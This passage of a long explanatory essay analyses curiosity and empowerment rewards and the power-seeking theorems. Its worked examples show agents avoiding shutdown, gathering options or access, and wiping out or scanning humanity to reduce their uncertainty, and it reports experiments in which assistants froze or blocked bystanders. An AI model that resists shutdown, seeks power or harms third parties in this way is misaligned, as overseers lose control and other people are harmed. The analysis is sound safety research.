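But the AI would give up little by keeping people only once it has plenty of other places to go. Before that, Earth may be most of what it has. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, an online commentary on the interview, adds that the robots needn't be alike, because an AI that valued variety could make each one different. The reply also gives the AI a reason to keep some people alive, but not to let them run their own lives. Musk accepts much of this. He told Patel that he doesn't expect humans to control something vastly more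 intelligent than they are, and that an AI might not stick to its mission, but he thinks it's better to try than not to.

### Which curiosity reward would protect people?

"Interesting" isn't a formula, and the formulas that researchers use under the name of curiosity give different answers about people.

Surprisal is the objective least suited to giving an AI reasons to protect people. Suppose a person can do any of eight things next, and the AI's model correctly gives one of them a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest equally among the other seven. Watching the person gives the AI an average reward of 2.4 bits, while watching a random device with eight equally likely outputs gives it 3. For any fixed number of outcomes, average surprisal is highest when all of them are equally likely, so the AI gets less reward from a person who is at all predictable than from the device. Alexander raises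 this worry that random noise might attract the AI more than people do.

Under a novelty bonus, people remain a source of reward as long as they keep producing unfamiliar observations, even if their behavior is predictable. A city does this for a long time, but so does a machine that generates new images, and the machine is easier to run. An agent rewarded for learning progress gains nothing from noise, but its reward from people stops once its model of them stops improving, as with the happy rats. A reward for compression progress has the same limit, and an agent could also exploit it with the encryption machine.

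Information gain looks the most promising objective for protecting people, because it doesn't reward noise and people are a rich source of things to learn. But this depends heavily on what the AI is supposed to be uncertain about. The commentary on Musk's interview objects that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". That objection holds for one version of the reward but not another.

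Suppose humanity has eight equally likely futures, and an AI would have to wait 20 years to see which one happens. If the AI is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about what will actually happen, waiting earns it 3 bits. Wiping out humanity also earns 3 bits, because it leaves no doubt about the outcome, but it earns them immediately. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, the 3 bits from waiting are worth only 1.1 bits now.

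Now suppose the reward is for finding out which of the eight futures people would produce if left alone. The answer is fixed before the AI acts, and wiping out humanity wouldn't reveal it, so doing that earns nothing, while waiting still earns 1.1. This version gives the AI a reason to keep people alive and even to leave them undisturbed, provided it can't work out the answer sooner by other means.

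This reason to protect people lasts only while the AI is uncertain. If it could get the same 3 bits next year by scanning everyone's brain and running a simulation, that plan would be worth 2.85 under the formula, and the AI would prefer it whether or not anyone survived the scan. To rule this out, a designer would have to add limits on what may happen to people while the AI is learning, which brings back the question of whose morality to use.

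In an interview released on 1 December 2026, which 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) summarises in Chinese, Musk later suggested that an AI could have a different kind of objective, to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. That goal is closer to empowerment than to curiosity because it concerns what people can do, not what the AI knows.

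## Does empowerment make keeping options open a goal in itself?

An agent rewarded for curiosity has a reason to keep running only while it expects to see or learn something later. An agent rewarded for empowerment has a reason to keep running even when there is nothing new to see or learn. If it earns its $n$-step empowerment at every step, its return is

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}_n(s_t),$$

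and every term measures only how many distinguishable futures the agent could choose between. The formula has no term for what any of those futures is good for. A perfect maximiser therefore prefers open options even if no further goal will ever need them, so option-seeking is a final goal here.

Suppose a robot on the open floor of the earlier grid can carry a parcel into a storeroom that locks behind it. A robot that earns 1 for the delivery and nothing else goes in, because being locked in doesn't reduce its reward. A robot that earns one-step empowerment gets 2.32 bits per step outside and zero inside, so with a discount factor of 0.95, staying out is worth about 46 bits. It would earn this even if it stood still forever, because empowerment depends on where the robot could move, whether or not it does.

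Being switched off scores zero, like being locked in the storeroom, so a perfect maximiser of empowerment avoids being switched off unless avoiding it would reduce its control more elsewhere.

### What the designer still decides

How much this matters depends on choices the formula leaves open, starting with the horizon $n$. If the robot's owner switches it off for two steps and it then restarts by itself, its empowerment at a one-step horizon is zero until it restarts. At a five-step horizon, the robot still has three free moves left when it is switched off, enough to reach 25 cells, so its empowerment falls only from 5.93 bits to 4.64. A permanent shutdown reduces empowerment to zero at every horizon.

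The horizon also determines which places count as open. An agent in a lift that serves twelve tiny landings can reach the same twelve destinations in one step or five, so its empowerment is 3.58 bits at either horizon. On the open floor, its empowerment is 2.32 bits over one step and 5.93 bits over five. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore prefer the lift if it looks one step ahead and the floor if it looks five steps ahead.

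The designer also chooses which variables make up the future state. If the only variable is tomorrow's weather, the agent scores zero whether it is on or off, so it gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. If the company's bank balance counts, the agent has a reason to get the account password. People can still affect the score when they are left out of the future state. If the robot's position counts and a guard controls the door, influencing the guard lets the robot reach more places.

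Designers usually add empowerment to a task reward with some weight $\beta$. Suppose that complying with a shutdown request earns a one-time task reward of 10, while staying on earns no task reward, just an empowerment bonus of $2.32\beta$ per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent complies if $\beta$ is below about 0.22. Below that threshold, empowerment still gives the agent an incentive to stay on, but the task reward outweighs it.

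### POWER and empowerment

Empowerment is not the only attempt to put a number on open options. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a quantity they call POWER, which averages how well an agent could do from a given state over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

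Here $R$ is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, and $V^*_R$ is the best return the agent can get under it. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent must pick one of several rooms and stay there, and each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its POWER is then the average reward of the best room. An agent that is switched off has only one state available to it.

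| Situation | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 rooms | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 10 rooms | 3.32 bits | 0.91 |
| 50 rooms | 5.64 bits | 0.98 |
| 100 rooms | 6.64 bits | 0.99 |

Both measures rise with the number of rooms, but POWER soon levels off, because the best of 50 rooms is already nearly as good as a room can be. Empowerment gains one bit every time the number of rooms doubles. An agent that maximises empowerment would put some effort into reaching a second 50 rooms, even though they would hardly help with the average goal.

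Empowerment and POWER can also rank situations differently. Suppose a traveller spends one day in Paris or Rome and then moves permanently to Oslo or Cairo. A fixed ticket goes from Paris to Oslo or from Rome to Cairo, and a flexible ticket allows any combination. Empowerment depends only on where the traveller can be after $n$ steps, which is always one of two cities, so it is 1 bit for both tickets at every horizon. But only the flexible ticket lets someone who loves Paris and Cairo visit both. With the same random rewards as before and a discount factor of 0.5, POWER is 0.67 for the flexible ticket and 0.62 for the fixed one.

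Turner and colleagues use an example with the same structure as this one to argue that POWER is the better measure. They also point out that empowerment may not converge as the horizon grows. For example, a courier who delivers to one of two houses and must then return to the depot has 1 bit of empowerment at odd horizons and none at even ones. They accept that measuring control over whole journeys could fix the traveller's case, since it would give the flexible ticket 2 bits and the fixed ticket 1 bit.

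One weakness of POWER is that it depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gives reward only for being off, then being off has the highest POWER. Empowerment needs no such distribution, but only because it counts futures regardless of whether anyone would want them.

### What the power-seeking theorem covers

Turner and colleagues use POWER to describe agents that are rewarded for something other than POWER. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three rooms or switched off, and it maximises its average reward over an endless run. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four end states in 24 different orders. Being off gets the 4 in six of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. With thousands of possible end states, as in the video game *Pac-Man*, the agent does better by staying alive under almost every order.

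The theorems generalise this kind of counting to environments with finitely many states, where the state fixes the reward and agents follow optimal policies. The rewards may come from any probability distribution. If one choice leads to a larger set of possible end states than another, and the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, then "most" ways of shuffling rewards among states, meaning at least half, favour the larger set.

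In this argument, options are only a means to an end. Each of 18 agents has the goal of reaching one particular room and would lose nothing if the other doors locked. The other six switch themselves off. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment where one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second move is optimal with probability 2/3. An agent with a definite goal may therefore do better by passing up power, but an empowerment maximiser has no goal besides empowerment.

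The result doesn't directly cover bonuses that depend on history, such as a first-visit bonus, because they don't give each state a fixed reward. Adding the list of visited places to the state fixes this, but it also changes how many ways the agent can settle. In the earlier world of a corridor, a kitchen and a study, suppose the agent can switch itself off anywhere. Without the list, it can settle in four ways, either in one of the three places or off. With the list, it can settle in twelve ways, four of which are off, one for each possible list. If every order of rewards is equally likely, the share of average-reward agents that would rather end up off rises from a quarter to a third.

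Even then, the theorem describes what most ways of reassigning the rewards among states favour, so it doesn't settle what one particular formula, such as a first-visit bonus, favours. In a finite world that bonus eventually runs out, so its long-run average is zero for every policy, and an agent that cares only about the average is indifferent to shutdown. Exact empowerment does fit the theorem's format, since it is fixed by the state, but it is clear without the theorem that being off scores zero.

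### Can options be ranked by power?

Philosophers have questioned how much counting states proves. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either designers can deal with the threat by building a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all its states are much the same, and the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

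An empowerment maximiser can't avoid the problem this way. Thorstad's dilemma becomes a decision about which variables the designer includes. If the designer counts 1,000 states in Dreamland as different and the agent can reach any of them in one step, Dreamland scores 9.97 bits at every horizon, and the agent will give up a real building with fewer options to go there. If the designer treats them all as one state, Dreamland scores zero.

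Thorstad also objects that shuffling an agent's values is a poor guide to what the agent is likely to do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. This is a fair objection to using the theorem to predict what trained systems will do, since their designers don't choose rewards by shuffling. It doesn't apply to an agent whose reward is empowerment, because the argument that such an agent seeks options doesn't involve shuffling.

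Tarsney raises a more basic problem. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25 per cent, leaving the others at about 8 per cent each. The table shows each option's empowerment and its value to two agents.

| | Rule one out | Favour one |
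|---|---|---|
| Agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Empowerment | 0.152 bits | 0.133 bits |

An agent satisfied by every outcome but one wants to avoid that outcome, while an agent satisfied by only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of options can reliably predict which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. The main exception is an option that offers absolute or nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome suits both agents.

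Empowerment ranks every pair of options, and a maximiser will follow that ranking. But the ranking doesn't reliably match what either of these agents would want. With 20 outcomes instead of ten, favouring one outcome scores higher (0.079 bits against 0.074), although both agents' preferences stay the same.

### Is learning a form of empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can come directly from curiosity, even when power brings no extra reward. Their subject is Self-AIXI, a relative of the ideal reward-maximiser AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. In their version, the agent pays a penalty for the gap between its current mixture of policies, $\zeta$, and the optimal policy, $\pi^*$. (The original Self-AIXI has no such penalty.) They then derive an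 equation that, in simplified form, reads

$$\text{variational empowerment} = -\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i) + \text{empowerment}.$$

As the agent learns, the divergence shrinks to zero and the left-hand side rises. The paper concludes that a universal agent ends up maximising empowerment just by improving its policy.

The equation doesn't support this conclusion. Variational empowerment is an estimate that can fall short of the true value, and the divergence is the shortfall. With the earlier decoder, which gave the right action a probability of 0.9, the estimate for the open floor was 2.17 bits. Training that decoder to perfection would raise the estimate to 2.32 bits, but it wouldn't move the agent or open any doors. Training improves only the first term on the right side of the equation.

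If a sealed cell gives a task reward of 1 per step and nothing else gives as much, the optimal policy is to go in and stay. A perfect learner copies that policy, so the divergence falls to zero, but the agent then has no empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi themselves say that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, and that designers can reduce the weight of the empowerment term until the task reward dominates, so such an agent would go into the cell.

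The way the policies enter the equation is also a problem. Mutual information compares the probability of the actions once the result is known with their probability beforehand. Hayashi and Takahashi replace the first probability with the probability that the optimal policy chooses the actions. If the actions come from that same policy, the two probabilities are identical for a single action, so the mutual information is zero however much control the agent has.

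Curiosity and empowerment can also favour opposite actions. In the alarm environment, information gain favours inspecting, while empowerment favours playing. The paper's illustration compares a region where the agent has more actions and more information with one where it has fewer actions and less information, so it can't show whether the actions or the information attract the agent. A curious agent may still seek power because it needs time, instruments and access. The paper reports no experiments and gives no good reason to think that such an agent seeks power for its own sake.

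### Empowering people instead

A designer can also reward an AI for someone else's empowerment. Supporters argue that human values are hard to specify, but that health, money, knowledge and freedom of movement help with almost anything a person might want. An AI that maximised people's empowerment could therefore help them without knowing their goals, and it wouldn't lock in the values they have today. Supporters add that a system able to estimate its own empowerment could estimate a person's in much the same way, so a selfish AI and a helpful one would differ mainly in whose options they counted. They accept that the helpful AI would at first gather power for itself as a means of helping, and that for some time nobody could tell the two apart by watching them.

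Critics imagine an AI that makes a person type messages into a machine, which scrambles each one and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every message leads to a different universe, so the person's empowerment is enormous, even though they don't know which message does what. Subjective empowerment, which is calculated from what the person knows, would be zero until they learned the code, so it would give the AI a reason to teach them.

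Neither version works well for people who want fewer options. Someone trying to stop smoking may ask a friend to hide the cigarettes, and a president may prefer that nobody, including the president, can launch a missile alone. An AI that counts options would treat both as losses. In Tarsney's example with ten outcomes, the AI would offer every user the option of ruling one out, even users who would much rather favour one.

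An assistant that tries to keep another agent's options open can get in that agent's way if it doesn't look far enough ahead. In 2021 Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues built an assistant that maximised how many states another agent, the leader, could reach. When it looked far enough ahead, it opened a door for the leader and didn't block a tunnel that led to a reward. When it looked less far ahead, it blocked the leader's path, because the leader would have had fewer choices inside the tunnel.

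### A coding assistant that stops early

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part that guessed their intentions wrongly. The method, called Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make:

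1. Take an existing program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable each possible length of the original continuation is.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a threshold that the designer sets.
4. Train the assistant to produce exactly that continuation.

This relates to empowerment because the entropy of a person's next keystroke limits how much information it can carry about the future. Typing an easily predicted keystroke gives the person almost no influence, so the assistant may as well type it for them. But a surprising keystroke may still change nothing important. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate a rough approximation, and it doesn't measure how much control the user has after accepting a suggestion.

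They trained three small models on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. Another language model wrote these solutions and played the human programmer in the main test, on 554 new problems. The programmer solved more of them with Empower than with any of the alternatives, which included assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. Its success rate with Empower was on average 192 per cent higher than with an assistant trained in one of these other ways. For one of the three models, its success rate with Empower was more than twice that with the best alternative.

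Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each without knowing which was which. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
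| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.015$), although only 18 people took part. More participants also found Empower's suggestions relevant, but that could easily be chance. Because Empower's suggestions were about half as long and came less often, the human study can't separate the benefit of stopping at the right place from that of interrupting less. The simulated comparisons with fixed-length suggestions are better evidence on that point. All the tasks were competition-style puzzles, unlike most everyday programming.

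Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could produce a general power-seeking agent by training an assistant to empower itself. They say their own method doesn't carry this risk, because it concerns the human's options. That is reasonable for an assistant that only completes lines of code, but an assistant that could act in the world might need power of its own to empower its user.

### When help costs someone else

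One person can have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, so each has complete power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's gain in power is more likely to be another's loss.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps only its user. They generated 400 small grid worlds with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which moved whenever they reached it. One assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment three steps ahead, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with that. A bystander counted as disempowered if they had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

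| What the assistant could do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The headline range of 27 to 96 per cent therefore combines results from two objectives, and the 96 per cent comes from the goal-inferring assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The empowerment assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

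The assistants also got in the way without freezing anyone. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stayed in it. When a bystander started trapped in a corner, the assistant left them there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

These rates count any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small. An assistant that helped and harmed bystanders equally often would score around 50 per cent. The empowerment assistant scored 27 and 31 per cent, so most bystanders were no worse off than with a random assistant. The experiment therefore shows that this objective can harm third parties, but not that it usually does. The differences between the two objectives are large and statistically clear only in the bottom two rows, where the assistants had the most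 freedom to act.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The formula also does not determine how much weight each person should get.

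### Measuring the empowerment of language models

Researchers can also use empowerment to evaluate an agent that was never trained on it. Song and colleagues propose it as a measure of general ability that doesn't require a list of tasks. In the theory behind this proposal, if rewards are spread evenly over all states, an agent's average reward has a lower bound that rises with its on-policy empowerment, which is based on the actions the agent usually takes.

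The results fit the theory. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods, empowerment was higher when the disks were spread out, because more moves were possible. Legal moves scored much higher than illegal ones, which change nothing. As the researchers added disks to the puzzle or boxes to a grid, the agents' empowerment fell further below the theoretical maximum, and their average reward fell with it. Empowerment was also strongly correlated with success in more realistic tests of web browsing and tool use, and actions with high empowerment were often turning points in a task.

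None of this shows that the agents wanted options. The prompts in the games gave them particular goals, and an agent that is good at reaching goals will have a lot of influence over where it ends up. A competent assistant could therefore get the same score as an agent that was hoarding access.

Low empowerment could serve as a warning that an agent is entering a state it can't get out of. Empowerment was low for the agent shut in by immovable boxes, which could only move back and forth between two squares. The warning would be less reliable in other cases. An agent waiting for a web page to load has almost no influence for a few seconds and then regains it. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database can still browse, write and run programs as before, so its score would show the loss only if the future state used to calculate it included the database's contents.

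## What do agents trained on these rewards go on to pursue?

The reward determines which behaviour training reinforces. After training, the agent is usually a network with fixed weights that no longer receives any intrinsic reward, so what it does depends on what it learned during training. A high empowerment score therefore doesn't show that an agent wants options, and training on a curiosity reward doesn't show that it wants to find things out.

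*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a trained agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designer rewarded. One example is the agent that kept collecting keys after it had run out of boxes to open.

### Habits and rules

In the earlier world of a corridor, a kitchen and a study, if a policy can't see the visit counts, it adapts to a lifelong count bonus only through training. At any moment it contains only a preference for one door. If training stops while the policy favours the study, the agent keeps going there long after the study has become the more familiar room.

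An agent that remembers the current episode could learn a more general rule. If every episode takes place in a new building and the bonus rewards the first visit to each room, the agent could learn to enter rooms it hasn't entered yet. This rule works in buildings the agent has never seen, and the agent could keep following it after the designer removes the bonus.

An agent with memory can learn a rule such as "go where I haven't been", but it may not. In *Super Mario Bros.*, new scenery appears as the player moves right, so an agent that follows the rule "move right" earns almost the same curiosity reward. Testing the agent on a level where new scenery appears to the left would show which rule it had learned. Theorems showing that certain bonuses leave the best policy unchanged don't establish which policy a particular network will learn.

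### Skills that come and go

Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, tracked the behavior of two simulated robots over 100,000 episodes of training with prediction error as the only reward. One was an arm with a three-fingered gripper, working in a bin with sloping walls that held two cubes. The other was a humanoid with 20 joints. Neither policy had a memory or received the dynamics model's errors as input.

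The reward changed every time the dynamics model trained. To use data efficiently, the policy learned from stored experience whose rewards came from different versions of the model. With the paper's settings, the policy was always learning from a mixture of about 780 recent versions of the reward.

The robots' behaviour kept changing too:

| Episodes so far | Arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First few thousand | Pushes both cubes around | Learns to stay upright |
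| 15,000 to 30,000 | Comes to prefer the red cube and learns to lift it | Stumbles forwards and backwards |
| About 40,000 | Carries cubes long distances and out of the work area | Balances on one foot, catches itself when falling and sits down |
| About 55,000 | Still moving cubes around | Goes back to walking, now with quick turns and backward leaps |
| 70,000 to 80,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners, then tries moving both at once | Goes back to balancing, with knee bends and stretches |

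Each timeline comes from a single run. Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes and tested each copy 20 times on reaching for and lifting each cube, or on walking forwards and backwards. These tests confirm that lifting and walking emerged and then faded, but the rest of each timeline comes from watching the robots. The humanoid's early tendency to stay upright also has a simple explanation. Its episodes ended when it was about to fall, which cut off its reward.

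At 25,000 episodes, an observer might have concluded that the arm wanted to lift the red cube. A copy saved then would keep lifting it indefinitely, no matter how well the dynamics model had learned to predict the result, because the copy has no access to that model. The arm that stayed in training moved on to other things. Neither arm needs a goal of finding surprises, because the training process did the searching by repeatedly replacing one habit with another.

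Groth and colleagues trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it call on five of the saved copies, frozen and chosen at random from one stage of the curiosity run. Copies from the first 10,000 episodes helped less. With copies from either of the next two 10,000-episode stages, the new policy learned about as well as one trained with extra rewards the researchers had designed for reaching and moving the cube. Curiosity had therefore produced skills that helped with a task it never rewarded, but those skills lasted only because the researchers had saved copies during the run.

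### Taking curiosity to a new level

We can tell more about what a policy has learned by testing it in an unfamiliar place. Pathak and colleagues did this with agents whose recurrent networks gave them some memory. They trained the agents on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* using only curiosity, then tested them on the next two levels, with and without further curiosity training. The table gives the average distance the agents covered. On the first level, the average was 711.

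| Training before the test | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| New level only, 3.5 million iterations (Level 2) or 5 million (Level 3) | 456 | 42 |

With no further training and no bonus, the agent got much further on Level 3 than agents trained there from scratch. Pathak and colleagues describe this as good generalisation because Level 3 has different enemies and a different layout. The same agent got almost nowhere on Level 2, and they suggest this is because Level 2 takes place at night, while the other two levels are in daylight. A general tendency to seek the unseen should not depend much on the time of day, so the agent had probably learned something closer to running right and jumping over things in daylight.

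Further training on Level 2 fixed the problem. The agent then passed the 600 mark in 43 per cent of attempts, compared with 28 per cent after 3.5 million iterations on Level 2 alone, though its average distance was not clearly better.

On Level 3, further training made the agent worse. It kept reaching a point that it couldn't get past, and it had already learned everything before that point, so it earned almost no curiosity reward. With so little reward to learn from, its policy gradually got worse. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom, although the agent lost the ability to play instead of looking for something else to do, as a bored person would. If the agent had acquired a tendency to seek new places, it didn't last, even though curiosity was still the training objective.

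They also trained an agent on curiosity in one 3D maze, then moved it to a maze with different walls and a different layout, where it earned a reward for reaching a goal about 350 steps away. It learned faster and scored higher in the end than an agent trained from the start in the new maze on both curiosity and the goal. In earlier tests without any task, curious agents had learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls. That skill would help in any maze, so we can't tell from the faster learning whether the agent also kept an interest in seeing new rooms.

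### A reward that learns when to stop

Curiosity that serves a task should end once the agent has found what it needs. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, let a program work out for itself when to reward exploration. Their intrinsic reward came from a recurrent network that read the agent's entire lifetime, meaning everything it had done over hundreds of episodes. The procedure was:

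1. Start a new agent with a random policy and give it a task drawn from some family of tasks.
2. Let the agent learn for a lifetime, using only the reward network's output.
3. Adjust the reward network so that future agents will collect more of the task's own reward over their lifetimes.
4. Repeat with another new agent. Only the reward network carries over.

In one family of tasks, the goal was an invisible square in a set of rooms. It stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and then moved. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to go straight back to it in later episodes. Count-based and prediction-error bonuses kept encouraging exploration even after agents had found the goal.

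Another family of tasks had three objects. Object A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B was never worth more than 0, and C was never worth less than 0. The learned reward led agents to try A and C in the first few episodes, because either might be worth having, and then go back to whichever was better. Agents left B alone, even though its exact value was uncertain too.

In a third family, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, which made agents less committed to the object they were collecting and let them switch sooner. Zheng and colleagues had not asked for this flexibility, but it helped agents earn more over a lifetime, so it is a small example of keeping options open as a means to an end.

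Agents did much worse when the reward network saw only the current step, so the network needed the history to train them well. Only the reward network kept that history, since the agents' policies couldn't pass information from one episode to the next. An agent cut off from the reward network would have been left with the behavior it had learned most recently.

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with a recurrent policy that took an agent's whole lifetime of experience as input and was trained directly on the task's reward. This policy learned to explore and then stop exploring without any intrinsic reward, and it performed better than agents that started from scratch with the learned reward. It performed poorly when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, whereas new agents could still learn from the learned reward. The experiment shows that a network with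 memory can learn when to explore. Because both methods were optimized for the task's reward, it doesn't show what such a network would learn from a bonus that rewarded novelty for its own sake.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

These questions also apply to language models, because developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the models' reasoning. Typically the model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common version, each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in the group is correct, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Over time the model also tends to settle on a few ways of solving problems, which makes extra attempts less useful.

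Novelty bonuses are one response. They differ from the bonuses in games in what the policy takes as input. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state in this setting as the prompt plus the text written so far, so it doesn't include the other answers in the group or answers from earlier training. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra nine times out of ten and by geometry once. A bonus for unusual answers will make it choose more evenly between the two, but can't teach it to use the method it hasn't used yet, because the state doesn't include which method it used last time.

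#### Novelty in the direction of learning

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, define an unusual answer as one that would change the model in an unusual direction. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a problem. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1.
2. For each answer $i$, the program calculates a vector $\Phi_i$ that summarises how making that answer more likely would push on the model's final layer. This uses numbers the model has already produced while writing.
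3. The program compares the directions of these vectors and gives each answer a novelty score,
$$\nu_i = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} \cos^2(\Phi_i, \Phi_j)}.$$
The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1, and a correct answer gets about seven times the weight of a wrong one.
4. The program multiplies the reward by $1 + \lambda\nu_i$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus, and limits the result to between −3 and 3.

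If an answer has a cosine of 0.9 with every other answer, its novelty score is 0.44. If the cosine is 0.1, the score is 0.99. With $\lambda = 0.5$, and leaving out a rescaling step, the first answer would earn 1.22 if correct and −1.22 if wrong. The second would earn 1.50 or −1.50, so a wrong answer is penalized more for being unusual. Liang and colleagues reason that a wrong answer close to the correct ones may be a near miss, while one that resembles none of them is probably nonsense.

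Two small models were trained on 7,500 maths problems. The table gives the larger model's results, in per cent, on MATH-500 and the harder AIME25. "Any of 16" means at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

| Training method | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, any of 16 | AIME25, one attempt | AIME25, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.9 | 90.8 | 10.0 | 32.5 |
| With a bonus for randomness | 79.0 | 93.2 | 16.1 | 41.5 |
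| With novelty judged by a separate model | 80.0 | 93.5 | 17.5 | 39.8 |
| With novelty judged by learning direction | 80.8 | 93.6 | 20.1 | 45.0 |

The new method came first in every column, but a plain bonus for randomness produced more than half of its gain over GRPO in each one. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so the new method's 2.6-point single-attempt lead over the next method there amounts to less than one problem.

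Measured novelty also depended on the metric. The new method's answers were much less alike than GRPO's in their learning directions, with an average cosine of 0.06 instead of 0.21, but slightly more alike in meaning, as measured by a separate model.

#### Novelty against a memory of past answers

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, use something closer to a lifelong novelty bonus:

1. For each problem, the program stores a vector representing the meaning of every answer the model has written, including the others in the current group.
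2. A new answer that is correct earns a bonus of 1 minus its cosine similarity to the closest stored answer. A wrong answer earns no bonus.
3. The program calculates the usual GRPO scores and then adds the bonus, multiplied by a constant.

Adding the bonus after computing the GRPO scores matters when the model finds a problem easy. If all six answers in a group are correct, their GRPO scores are all zero, but the model can still learn something from the bonuses. An answer with a similarity of 0.95 to an earlier one gets a bonus of 0.05 times the constant, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.4 times the constant. When every answer in a group is wrong, a second part of the method restarts the model from a promising point partway through a failed attempt.

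Across six sets of maths problems, a small model trained with GRPO solved an average of 47.1 per cent at the first attempt and 66.4 per cent within 16 attempts. Adding only the novelty bonus raised these figures to 51.1 and 70.6 per cent. Adding only restarting raised the first figure by less than a point and lowered the second by 1.2 points. Adding both raised them to 52.0 and 73.2 per cent. With a different model, the full method produced smaller gains of 1.0 and 2.6 points.

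Hu and colleagues ran these tests without the bonus, so the extra variety did outlast it. But like the robot arm's lifting, it lasted as part of a set of fixed weights. Both methods also give the extra reward only for correct answers, so neither rewards novelty for its own sake.

Other methods reward surprise more directly. Curiosity-Driven Exploration, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives a bonus for answers to which the model assigned a low probability, and another when several estimates of an answer's value disagree. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can raise this kind of novelty score by writing incoherently. They found no common benchmark for such bonuses in their survey, and they consider it an open question whether the more elaborate ones capture meaningful novelty. INTUITOR, one of the methods they list, does nearly the opposite and rewards the model only for being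 certain.

### Is a bonus needed for variety?

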